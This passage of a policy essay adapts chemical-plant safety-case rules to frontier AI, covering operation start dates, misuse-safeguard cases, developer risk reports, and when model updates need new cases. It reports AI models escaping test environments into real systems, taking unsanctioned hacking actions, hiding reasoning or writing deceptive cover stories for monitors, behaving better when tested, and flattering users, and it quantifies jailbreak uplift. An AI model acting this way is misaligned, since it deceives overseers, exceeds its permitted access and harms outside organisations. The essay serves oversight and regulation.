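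They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. A report based on plans is especially prone to this, because there is no plant or model to compare it with. Requiring a developer to record the model's expected loss and abilities before the run would partly remedy this, because the regulator could compare the forecasts with the results a few months later. If a company's forecasts have been wrong in the same direction three times, the regulator should not give its fourth the benefit of the doubt.

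### Where construction ends

A chemical company finishes its plant before it starts production, but a model can improve greatly after pre-training, as GPT-4o and o3 show. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that capabilities began to improve faster around the time companies introduced reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports Kaplan as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing the loss.

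A rule that covered only pre-training could therefore miss much of the risk, and companies could adapt to it. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the delay finding better ways to train. A report required only for pre-training would have the same weaknesses.

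The developer could instead describe the whole training programme in its first report, including how much reinforcement learning it plans, on what kinds of task, and with how much computing power. It would then have to return to the regulator before exceeding the plan. HSE allows something similar when it accepts a rolling programme of reports for a site that a company builds in phases. Training would still have no natural end, but the developer would propose one in its report and the regulator could question it.

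Secrecy is a more practical difficulty, because a full account of a company's data, methods and computing power would be very useful to its rivals. Pachocki says that OpenAI thought carefully before publishing even its loss figures, because they give competitors a clearer view of its position. A regulator would probably have to receive the details in confidence and publish a summary. It would also need security good enough to deserve the company's trust.

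### What the report could claim

A credible first-stage report would argue that the company can carry out a particular training programme safely, and would leave the safety of the finished product to a later report.

| Claim | Evidence available before the run | What would reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training will stay within a stated size and method | Computing budget, data sources, architecture, plan for reinforcement learning | More computing power, new data or a new method |
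| The loss will fall within a stated range, and the safeguards allow for abilities above the company's central forecast | Test runs at several scales, the results of earlier forecasts | A loss outside the range, or a test result above the level allowed for |
| The model will remember little about named dangerous subjects | Design of the filter, its error rate on a sample that people have checked, attacks on small filtered models | Further training on the subject, access to search tools, poor test results |
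| Outsiders cannot take the weights, and the model cannot act outside its training environment | Security audit, list of people with access, limits on network connections | An intrusion, wider access, or any escape from the limits |
| Staff will notice dangerous abilities in time and stop | Dates of tests, results that trigger a pause, name of the person who decides | A missed test, or signs that the model behaves differently when tested |

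The claims about size and filtering are the easiest to support, because a reviewer can inspect the plans and the data. The claim about containment is harder to support, and after the incident at OpenAI a regulator should ask for more than a network diagram. The last claim depends on tests that can miss things, so the developer should set the trigger well below the level at which the model becomes dangerous, and test often enough that the model could not go from the trigger to that level between tests.

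Before training, a developer could not credibly claim that its model will be honest or safe for the public to use. Under a rule like the one in the 1999 regulations, which excused operators from giving information they could not yet have, the developer would leave those parts of the report blank and say when it expects to fill them in.

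## When does a model start operating, and what must be shown before it does?

An ammonia terminal starts operating when its crew first lets ammonia into the tank, and everyone on the site knows the date. For a frontier model, at least four dates could count: its first run with tools during training, its first use by the developer's own staff, its release to selected customers, and its release to the public. If the law sets a late date, the model will be used a lot before anyone outside the company has read a safety case.

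### Four possible starting dates

In the earlier example, a company releases a model on 1 October after its researchers have used it since July. Suppose also that the model began to write and run code on 1 May, during training, so that software could score the results, and that 50 selected customers got access on 1 September.

| Start of operation | Date | Use before the safety case is due | If the company never releases the model |
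|---|---|---|---|
| First run with tools | 1 May | None | Safety case still due |
| Internal deployment | 1 July | Two months of training with tools | Safety case still due |
| Limited release | 1 September | Also two months of work by staff | No safety case |
| Public release | 1 October | Also a month of use by selected customers | No safety case |

The last column already matters in practice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that staff use heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but that the company has no plans to release. A rule tied to release would therefore not have applied to it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

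The gap may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources say that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't show how widespread the doubts are. But if the companies did keep their strongest models internal, a rule based on release would cover only the weaker ones.

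An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 claims that misaligned models (those whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended) are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. Inside the company, a model may work on the code and data that go into its successors.

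Internal deployment is therefore a better starting date than either kind of release. The first-stage report should already cover tool use during training, but it is harder to decide which stage's report should cover testing. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an internal-only research model and a second model, the two models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

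A workable definition is that a model starts operating when someone first uses it for anything other than training or testing, or first connects it to systems outside a closed environment, whichever comes sooner. The British exercise would count as operation because the testers had connected the model to the internet. OpenAI's test would not have counted until the models escaped, so the company would have had to justify its containment in the first-stage report.

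The definition also limits the paperwork. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models that it does not intend to release. Most of these would not need a second report if they never left a closed environment. Model 2 would have needed one before staff gave it its first real task. Releasing it later would count as a change to a model already in operation, and the company would have to extend its case to cover a much larger and less trustworthy group of users.

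### Three kinds of argument

In the inability argument sketched by Buhl and colleagues, a developer argues that its model cannot do serious harm. The argument works well while the model fails easy versions of a dangerous task. It fails once tests show that the model gives real help, and it weakens earlier if the tests become too easy. Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in capability. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

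If a model is capable of serious harm, the developer can argue that safeguards will prevent people from using it to cause that harm. These safeguards may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and banning suspicious users.

In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model itself does not pursue harmful aims, whoever is using it. The evidence includes how the model and its predecessors have behaved in tests and in use. Developers also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to find out whether their tests would detect it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview adds evidence from monitoring the training, and examines how well the model can keep secrets or reason without writing its reasoning down.

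The starting date affects which argument must be ready first. Before internal deployment, the developer mainly needs the alignment argument, because its staff are few and known to it but may give the model access to sensitive systems. The safeguards argument becomes essential when outsiders get access. A company that prepared its safety case only for release might spend months improving its filters while already using the model to write code, without having examined its alignment.

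### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind of argument in full. Its example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the assistant is incapable of helping. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase the risk above a threshold, which the developer might set in expected deaths or financial damage a year.

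Three claims support the conclusion that the assistant will not push the risk above T. The first is that it could do so only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. The second is that the risk from that route stays below T if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place.

The evidence for the first of these is expert judgement of capability test results. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work.

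The second claim needs the most evidence. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route, and the developer pays skilled outsiders, called red-teamers, to get answers to them. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer has got answered after a given number of hours. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer tells them but leaves their account open so the test can continue. It then adds to their hours the time a real user would need to get a new account, which a second team measures separately.

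The developer then has to turn hours into risk. With f(t) for the distribution of the time t that novices are willing to spend, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that a novice who spends time t will succeed. The developer estimates R with the safeguarded assistant available and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds:

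U = R(with assistant) − R(without)

Safeguards enter the calculation through p(t), by using up the novice's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten attempts a year, that each lasts six months, and that a success would do £1 billion of damage. With no assistant, a novice has a 0.1% chance. With an unguarded assistant, the chance is 2% after six months of work and 0.3% after two. The red team finds that evading the safeguards takes twice as long as the work itself, so a novice with six months gets only two months of useful help:

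without an assistant: 10 × £1 billion × 0.001 = £10 million a year
with an unguarded assistant: 10 × £1 billion × 0.02 = £200 million a year
with a safeguarded assistant: 10 × £1 billion × 0.003 = £30 million a year

The uplift is £20 million a year. If T is £25 million, the company can deploy.

Suppose someone then publishes a better jailbreak, a trick for getting around the safeguards, and a novice now spends only half as long on evasion as on the work. A novice with six months spends two on evasion and gets four months of help. If that gives a 1% chance of success, the uplift rises to £90 million, although the model hasn't changed.

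Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after deployment, and the developer promises to fix any problem within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a sudden collapse of all the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices need time to make use of the jailbreak, so the developer could restrict access before then.

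This argument is much more complete than a list of test results, and a reviewer can see which number to challenge, but it is also fragile. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they leave open what to do about harms that take only a few requests or a few days. The one-month promise also depends on the company being able to cut users off, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

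The example supports its third claim, that the safeguards will stay in place, with the developer's procedures and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and willing to remove them. Anthropic's experience suggests that a reviewer should also check for failures inside the company. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months in chats with contractors, covering 133 million exchanges, even though no attacker had disabled them.

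### What developers have published

Developers usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with a new model to report test results and describe safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports are closer to safety cases because they argue for a conclusion.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series and a trial run for it, concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The team finished the report in October, when customers had already been using the models since the summer or earlier. Anthropic (2025) stated that nothing under its safety policy yet depended on the result. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators saw both redacted and unredacted drafts.

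In 2026 the reports and the reviews became more frequent. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued, among other things, that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. That argument will stop being valid as models improve. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly.

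METR (2026) was less satisfied with a section on models that automate AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. It would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A regulator reading the same section before the model started operating would not have had this later evidence, and could have sent the section back under the Irish rules for chemical sites.

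The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the models that existed on 15 July, including Model 2. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The argument has eight main claims and depends heavily on the first, that the models are unlikely to be good at working against oversight without leaving traces. If that is true, it is reassuring that staff have found no traces of serious misalignment. Anthropic accepts that several of the later claims also fail if the first is false.

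Mowshowitz welcomes the report's candour but doubts that Anthropic would notice. Its models may have had internet access in about 141,000 runs of hacking tests that the company believed were closed to the internet, and in three cases they got into real systems. Staff found out only when events at OpenAI prompted them to search the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first search missed and a second search found in August.

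Outside reviewers have gained access over the year, though on Anthropic's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

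The public still has to take much of this on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The study examined models at the right stage and used the right kind of evidence, but the companies took part voluntarily and the models were already in use.

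All these documents fall short of a pre-operation report, mainly because of their timing. The August report describes a review that Anthropic holds before internal deployment, but outsiders read about it afterwards. The report's scope is also narrower than a full safety case would need. Mowshowitz objects that it leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, even though hacking incidents had just embarrassed two companies that summer. A verdict of "low" is also harder to test than a claim about a numerical threshold, even an uncertain one like Clymer's.

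### The trouble with adversaries

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks safety cases may be the wrong thing to borrow from safety engineering. Safety engineers mostly deal with complicated machines made of parts they understand. AI companies worry about adversaries, either people trying to misuse a model or the model itself, and their systems are fairly simple but made of parts that are hard to understand. He thinks information security is a poor guide too because, although it deals with adversaries, it is mostly about managing complexity.

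In the Irish example of the tank with a new toxic liquid, the operator could use a leak frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year because it could draw on years of experience with many similar tanks. Past frequencies are a poor guide to jailbreaks because, unlike metal fatigue, a person attacking a model deliberately looks for its weakest point, and once one person has found it, thousands can exploit it the same day.

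Some of Shlegeris's critics reply that the lack of good safety cases reflects how little researchers know so far, and that the purpose of alignment research is to fix this. Others point out that requiring companies to make the case would push them to do more of that research. The misuse example also shows that a safety case can account for adversaries if the developer pays people to act as them and plans for its safeguards to fail. This approach works best against novices, whom a developer can outspend, and is much less convincing when the adversary is a model more capable than the people testing it. The objection is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities in an AI safety case and to expect the case to expire sooner than one for a storage tank, but a company should still have to explain why it thinks its model is safe.

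### When a model can recognise a test

Unlike a steel tank, a model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. In the limitations of its August report, Anthropic says this awareness may be more common than it believes. Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a deceptive cover story for the people monitoring them.

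A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let h be the chance, before testing, that a model has harmful aims, and d the chance that the test exposes such a model. If harmless models always pass, the chance that a model which passes is harmful is

h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

Suppose h, the chance that a model has harmful aims, is 10%, and the test catches nine in ten harmful models. A pass then lowers that chance to about 1.1%. But if four in five harmful models recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 18% of all harmful models. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 8.4%, so the developer learns very little from the same result.

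The important rate is therefore how often a *harmful* model would recognise the test, and tests on ordinary models can't measure it. Mowshowitz similarly says that test awareness undermines the assessment most when a model is dangerously misaligned.

Clymer and colleagues address this problem in two sentences of their example. They argue that a model is unlikely to have aims that would be served by helping novices do harm, and that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to go undetected in testing. The first reason still seems fair for misuse, but the second dates from 2025, and a developer relying on it now would need new evidence.

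One remedy is to make the last test as close as possible to real work. Mowshowitz thinks a pilot with a few staff is valuable if the company monitors it properly. A regulator could treat such a pilot like the commissioning of the ammonia tank, as a short and risky period with its own rules. The company would have to describe the pilot in the pre-operation report. The model would have limited access, people would read its logs daily, and the company would wait for the results before allowing wider use.

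### How much assurance to ask for

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, doubts that companies will make really strong safety cases when it matters most. He puts the chance of such a case below 20% for the first AI that outperforms top human experts across the board, if a company builds it within four years. He roughly defines a strong case as one showing that a company's AI will never pose more than a 0.25% risk of existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime.

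Greenblatt has two main reasons. The company would have to protect the weights against the best state hackers, which he thinks nobody will manage in time. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Even if nearly all the evidence turned out well, he could only imagine getting the probability of scheming down to about 3%, twelve times his limit. The company would therefore also have to show that a scheming model could not do much damage.

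Greenblatt also does not expect companies to stop and wait until they can make the case. He would not want the more careful companies to do so, because they would lose their influence over the less careful ones. Some companies have since held work back, but only for weeks or months, whereas he was talking about years.

His forecast is about what companies will do under competitive pressure. A law that bound all of them would remove a careful company's best reason to go ahead without a good case, although he thinks strong government action is unlikely to come in time. The regulator would also have to be open about how much risk it accepts. It would probably have to refuse every such model for years if it required 0.25%, while accepting 5% would allow a risk that no chemical operator could propose, since the most HSE would tolerate was one accident with 50 deaths in 5,000 years.

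### What an inspector can measure

Before the ammonia terminal opens, an inspector can have the report's claims checked by physical tests. The contractor can fill the tank with water to test its strength. Technicians can X-ray the welds, measure the thickness of the steel and trip the high-level alarm to see whether the valve closes. The tank's size also limits the worst possible accident to a release of 15,000 tonnes.

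An inspector at an AI company can make some checks of this kind. The inspector can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the weights in use are the ones the company tested, check who has access, try to reach the internet from inside the closed environment, and send a forbidden request to see whether the filter is on. These checks take little effort, and they might well have revealed the contractors' missing filters and the test environments that were open to the internet.

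But inspectors have no equivalent of an X-ray that would show whether a model has harmful aims. Engineers can read every number in the weights and still be unable to say what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. A model also has nothing like a tank's capacity to limit the harm it could do, because that harm depends on what the model can access, how many copies are running and who is using them. For the claims that matter most, the reviewer has only samples of the model's behaviour and must judge how far they apply to the next million conversations.

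## When does a new model version need a new safety case?

A safety case reviewed before a model starts operating covers one set of weights, with particular tools, safeguards and users. Within weeks, the developer may have changed all four. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers freeze aircraft software after certification, while developers keep retraining AI systems and giving them new tools. Each change can invalidate earlier evidence. Writing a new safety case every time would be slow and mostly repetitive. The alternative is to decide which changes matter, a decision OpenAI got wrong in April 2025.

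### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night staff rewrote the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

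OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. For each update, staff tested many small adjustments to the training separately, combined them in one model, and then tested the result. This time the adjustments included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, was only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

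Automated tests of the combined model covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do, but also answers about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it and liked it. None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed this against the good results and launched it.

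Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone. It planned early trials with volunteers in some cases and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected a fairly subtle change.

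A rule worded like COMAH's would probably not have covered the update, because flattery is not a major accident. But a more dangerous change could get through in the same way. Like the wrong valves on the storage tanks, the fault came from a combination of steps that looked harmless, and the people who noticed it had no measurement to support their concern. Unlike a chemical company, OpenAI could put the old version back within a day.

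### Kinds of change

A safety case must define the system before anyone can tell whether the system has changed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. With such a loose definition, a company could add long-term memory or a hundred thousand users without contradicting its safety case.

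The table matches the main kinds of change to the triggers in COMAH.

| Change | Nearest COMAH trigger | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run | Construction of a new site | Well, though the developer can reuse parts of the old case |
| More post-training | Modification of a process | Partly, because retraining can affect behaviour far from its target |
| New tools or longer tasks | Modification of the site or process | Well, even though the weights stay the same |
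| Weaker filters or less monitoring | Modification, or a change to the safety management system | Partly, because COMAH lets an operator review management changes afterwards |
| Wider access | None | Poorly; the nearest case is new homes beside the site, which would count as a new fact |
| Newly found jailbreak | New facts or technical knowledge | Well in principle, but people can exploit it at once |
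| Better test that reveals a hidden ability | Better methods of assessing hazards | Well |
| Escape or other serious incident | Major accident or near miss | Well |

Wider access is the most important gap. Each new group of users may include someone who wants to misuse the model, whereas an ammonia tank is no more likely to leak because more people know about it. Another gap affects companies that build products on someone else's model. An ammonia supplier cannot remotely alter what is already in a customer's tank, but Lee and colleagues note that a developer may update its model without notice, which changes the product even though the product's owner has done nothing.

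*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar list for robots, which includes new users, new tasks and changes in what a robot is authorised to do, as well as retraining and replacement parts. This is a better starting point for AI than COMAH's list, which concentrates on equipment and substances.

### Where to draw the line

A regulator could require a new safety case once the computing operations used for further training since the last review exceed, say, 10% of those used in the original run. This is easy to calculate, but the amount of training is a poor guide to its effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that a few dozen steps of hostile retraining are usually enough to break ordinary safeguards. Other changes, such as connecting a model to the internet, involve no training at all. Small changes to ordinary software can also do great harm. The reviewers of Google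 DeepMind's case cite the faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

Measured capability is closer to what a regulator cares about. The developer runs the same tests on every version and reports if a score crosses a threshold. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind has an alert threshold for each dangerous capability. If a model stays below it, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests will not reach the dangerous level. The reviewers object that the company is working to improve some of these abilities, such as a model's awareness of its situation, because they make the product more useful. They want the safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

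The problem with GPT-4o was its behavior, so even a perfect capability test would have missed it. How a capability threshold applies also depends on its wording. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold for AI research after readers found the February wording unclear. Pistillo would replace such thresholds with a standard list of the component skills that lead up to a dangerous ability.

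Repeated small updates can defeat a capability threshold too. Suppose a developer must return to the regulator if an update raises a test score by more than 5%, and that each update raises it by 3%. After ten updates the score has risen by

1.03¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.34

or 34%, and the developer has never had to report anything. The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one the regulator reviewed, instead of the one before it.

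Reviews at fixed intervals also deal with gradual change, but the GPT-4o update was released and withdrawn within a week, so a six-monthly review would probably have missed it. Such reviews work even less well for a model that keeps learning while people use it, because the model has changed by the time the test results are ready. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that open-ended learning undermines periodic testing because the model's behaviour never settles.

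A change of use is a common dividing line for narrower systems. Under the same taxonomy, a developer must review a model's intended use after fine-tuning it for a new task, but not after retraining it for the original one. General-purpose models have no single task, and users can put them to new uses without asking anyone or waiting for a new version. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

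COMAH relies largely on the operator's own judgement. Judgement can take account of factors that no threshold covers, but it fails when the operator misses the danger or badly wants the change to go ahead. For example, Nypro's managers thought their bypass was routine pipework, and OpenAI thought its update was subtle.

Combining three rules would work better than relying on any one of them. Every change to the weights, tools, length of tasks, safeguards or group of users would need a short written assessment, signed by someone outside the team that wants the change. Crossing a computing or capability threshold would require a report to the regulator, whatever the assessment concluded. A regular review would cover the combined effect of changes since the last one.

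### Reporting only the differences

When a change needs a report, the developer can save work by basing the argument only on what has changed. A change report starts with the claims in the last full safety case, lists what the developer has changed, and explains whether the changes affect each claim. Irish chemical operators already list their changes for inspectors in this way.

Lee and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements from live use are within limits it set beforehand. It also records who approved the revised case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for changes to core behaviour or exposure to hazards.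 It adds that a better average score is not enough reason to deploy an update.

Under Lee and colleagues' template, a new version must show no statistically significant decline from the old one, and a developer can meet that standard by running a small test. Suppose the old version answers 2 out of 200 dangerous requests and the new one answers 4. The failure rate has doubled, but with so few failures the difference could easily be due to chance, so the update passes.

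A stricter rule would make the developer show that any increase is smaller than a stated margin. If both versions really fail at a rate p, the number of requests needed for each version is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.64 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the margin. The figures 1.64 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of passing an update whose failure rate has risen by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is no worse. With p at 1% and δ at half a percentage point, n is about 4,900. A developer can easily run that many automated requests. It could not pay skilled red-teamers to make 4,900 serious attempts on each version, so the evidence that matters most for misuse is also the most expensive to renew.

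### Indicators that flag a failed claim

A change report helps only if someone notices that it is due. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, in which software links the claims in a safety case to live measurements and helps staff revise the case when the measurements change. Lee and colleagues report that the proposal uses "Safety Performance Indicators" and was demonstrated on a safety case about cyber risks.

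The indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that each indicator belongs to a claim and has a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. Some indicators, such as faults in a vehicle's perception system, give early warning, while others, such as accident rates, only confirm a problem after it has occurred.

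In the invented numbers used earlier for Clymer and colleagues' misuse example, evading the safeguards took twice as long as the dangerous work, a ratio of 2. The developer could have its red team update this ratio every week and set a minimum of 1.8. If a new jailbreak cuts the ratio to 0.5, the software marks the claim and the conclusion that depends on it as false, and staff know which part of the argument to repair.

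Automotive suppliers and researchers have tried parts of this approach on simpler systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system for which Borg and colleagues combined a safety case with a monitor that detects inputs unlike those the system was trained to handle. According to *CUBICS* (2026), such monitors usually report only whether the system has broken a limit, not how likely a failure has become. The method in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* is meant to fill this gap by raising or lowering confidence in a claim as evidence arrives.

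Live indicators are especially useful when no one has deliberately changed anything. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* makes this point about medical devices, where the rules require new checks after a design change but generative AI's performance may drift without one. But an indicator only tracks what someone chose to measure. OpenAI was tracking users' ratings, which looked good. A model that hides its misbehaviour would also leave the indicators looking healthy, so live indicators are better evidence about jailbreaks than about alignment.

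### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. A manufacturer would normally have to apply again before making a significant change. Since December 2022, the law has offered an alternative. Under govinfo's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a manufacturer with an approved plan needs no supplemental application for a change that is consistent with it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts:

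1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact, including benefits, risks and how the manufacturer will reduce those risks.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, lists the protocol's four parts as data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also recommends a table that shows which parts apply to each modification. A manufacturer should propose only a limited number of specific changes that it can test, and must keep the device within its intended use. The impact assessment has to cover the changes together as well as one by one. OpenAI's separate tests could not show the combined effect of its changes.

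Before making a change, the manufacturer checks that the plan covers the change, that it has followed the protocol, and that it has met the performance targets. If so, it records the change and goes ahead. Otherwise it will usually need a new application. The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The plan allows retraining to make the system faster, as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level. The manufacturer can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate to hospitals without a new application. The plan does not cover using the system with a different dose of the drug, so the manufacturer has to apply again for that change.

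The law also prevents some gradual drift. Manufacturers often win clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. The statute, as govinfo reproduces it, allows comparison only with the version of the older device that the FDA cleared, before any changes made under a plan.

A frontier developer could propose a similar plan to retrain its model each month on recent documents, using the same filter and reward signals, provided that each new version passed a fixed set of safety tests. The plan would exclude new tools and longer tasks. A new reward signal, like the one in the GPT-4o update, would need a separate review. If the plan had allowed new reward signals, the update might well have passed, because nobody had written a test for the problem it caused.

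So far, there is little medical evidence for such plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use them between 2023 and 2025. The FDA also doubts that its older methods suit generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper said the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

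Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the options in the paper, which range from letting manufacturers document changes internally to requiring authorisation beforehand, with agreed plans as one possibility. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes in another company's underlying model, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that none of this is official guidance yet. Accepting more uncertainty in return for monitoring is more reasonable for a device that might misread some scans, since doctors can spot a pattern and stop using it, but it is a poor approach for a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

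### Version 1.1

A hypothetical company has a coding model that may work alone for 30 minutes before a person checks its work. In version 1.1, the company raises the limit to 12 hours, adds a notebook for tracking long tasks, and gives the model a little extra training on such tasks. Its engineers describe the update as minor. A change report might treat the claims in the version 1.0 safety case as follows.

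| Claim for version 1.0 | Status for 1.1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company removed texts on enhancing viruses from the pre-training data | Survives | The company has not repeated pre-training, and a search of the extra training data finds no such texts |
| Outsiders cannot take the weights | Survives | The servers, security and access list are the same |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Needs new evidence | The weights have changed, and a user could now spread a request over many hours |
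| The model does not work against its developers | Needs new evidence | No earlier test lasted more than 30 minutes |
| The model cannot carry out a complex cyberattack, because it loses track of long tasks | Fails | The update is meant to remove this weakness |
| A person checks the model's work before it can do lasting damage | Fails | The model can now work unchecked for 12 hours |

The last claim is far from true. Suppose staff start 200 sessions a day and each runs to its limit. Version 1.0 would work for a total of 100 hours a day, and version 1.1 for 2,400. If both versions take a seriously unsanctioned action once in every 10,000 hours, the company could expect one about every 100 days with the old version and about every four days with the new one. The reviewers would also have 24 times as many hours of logs to read.

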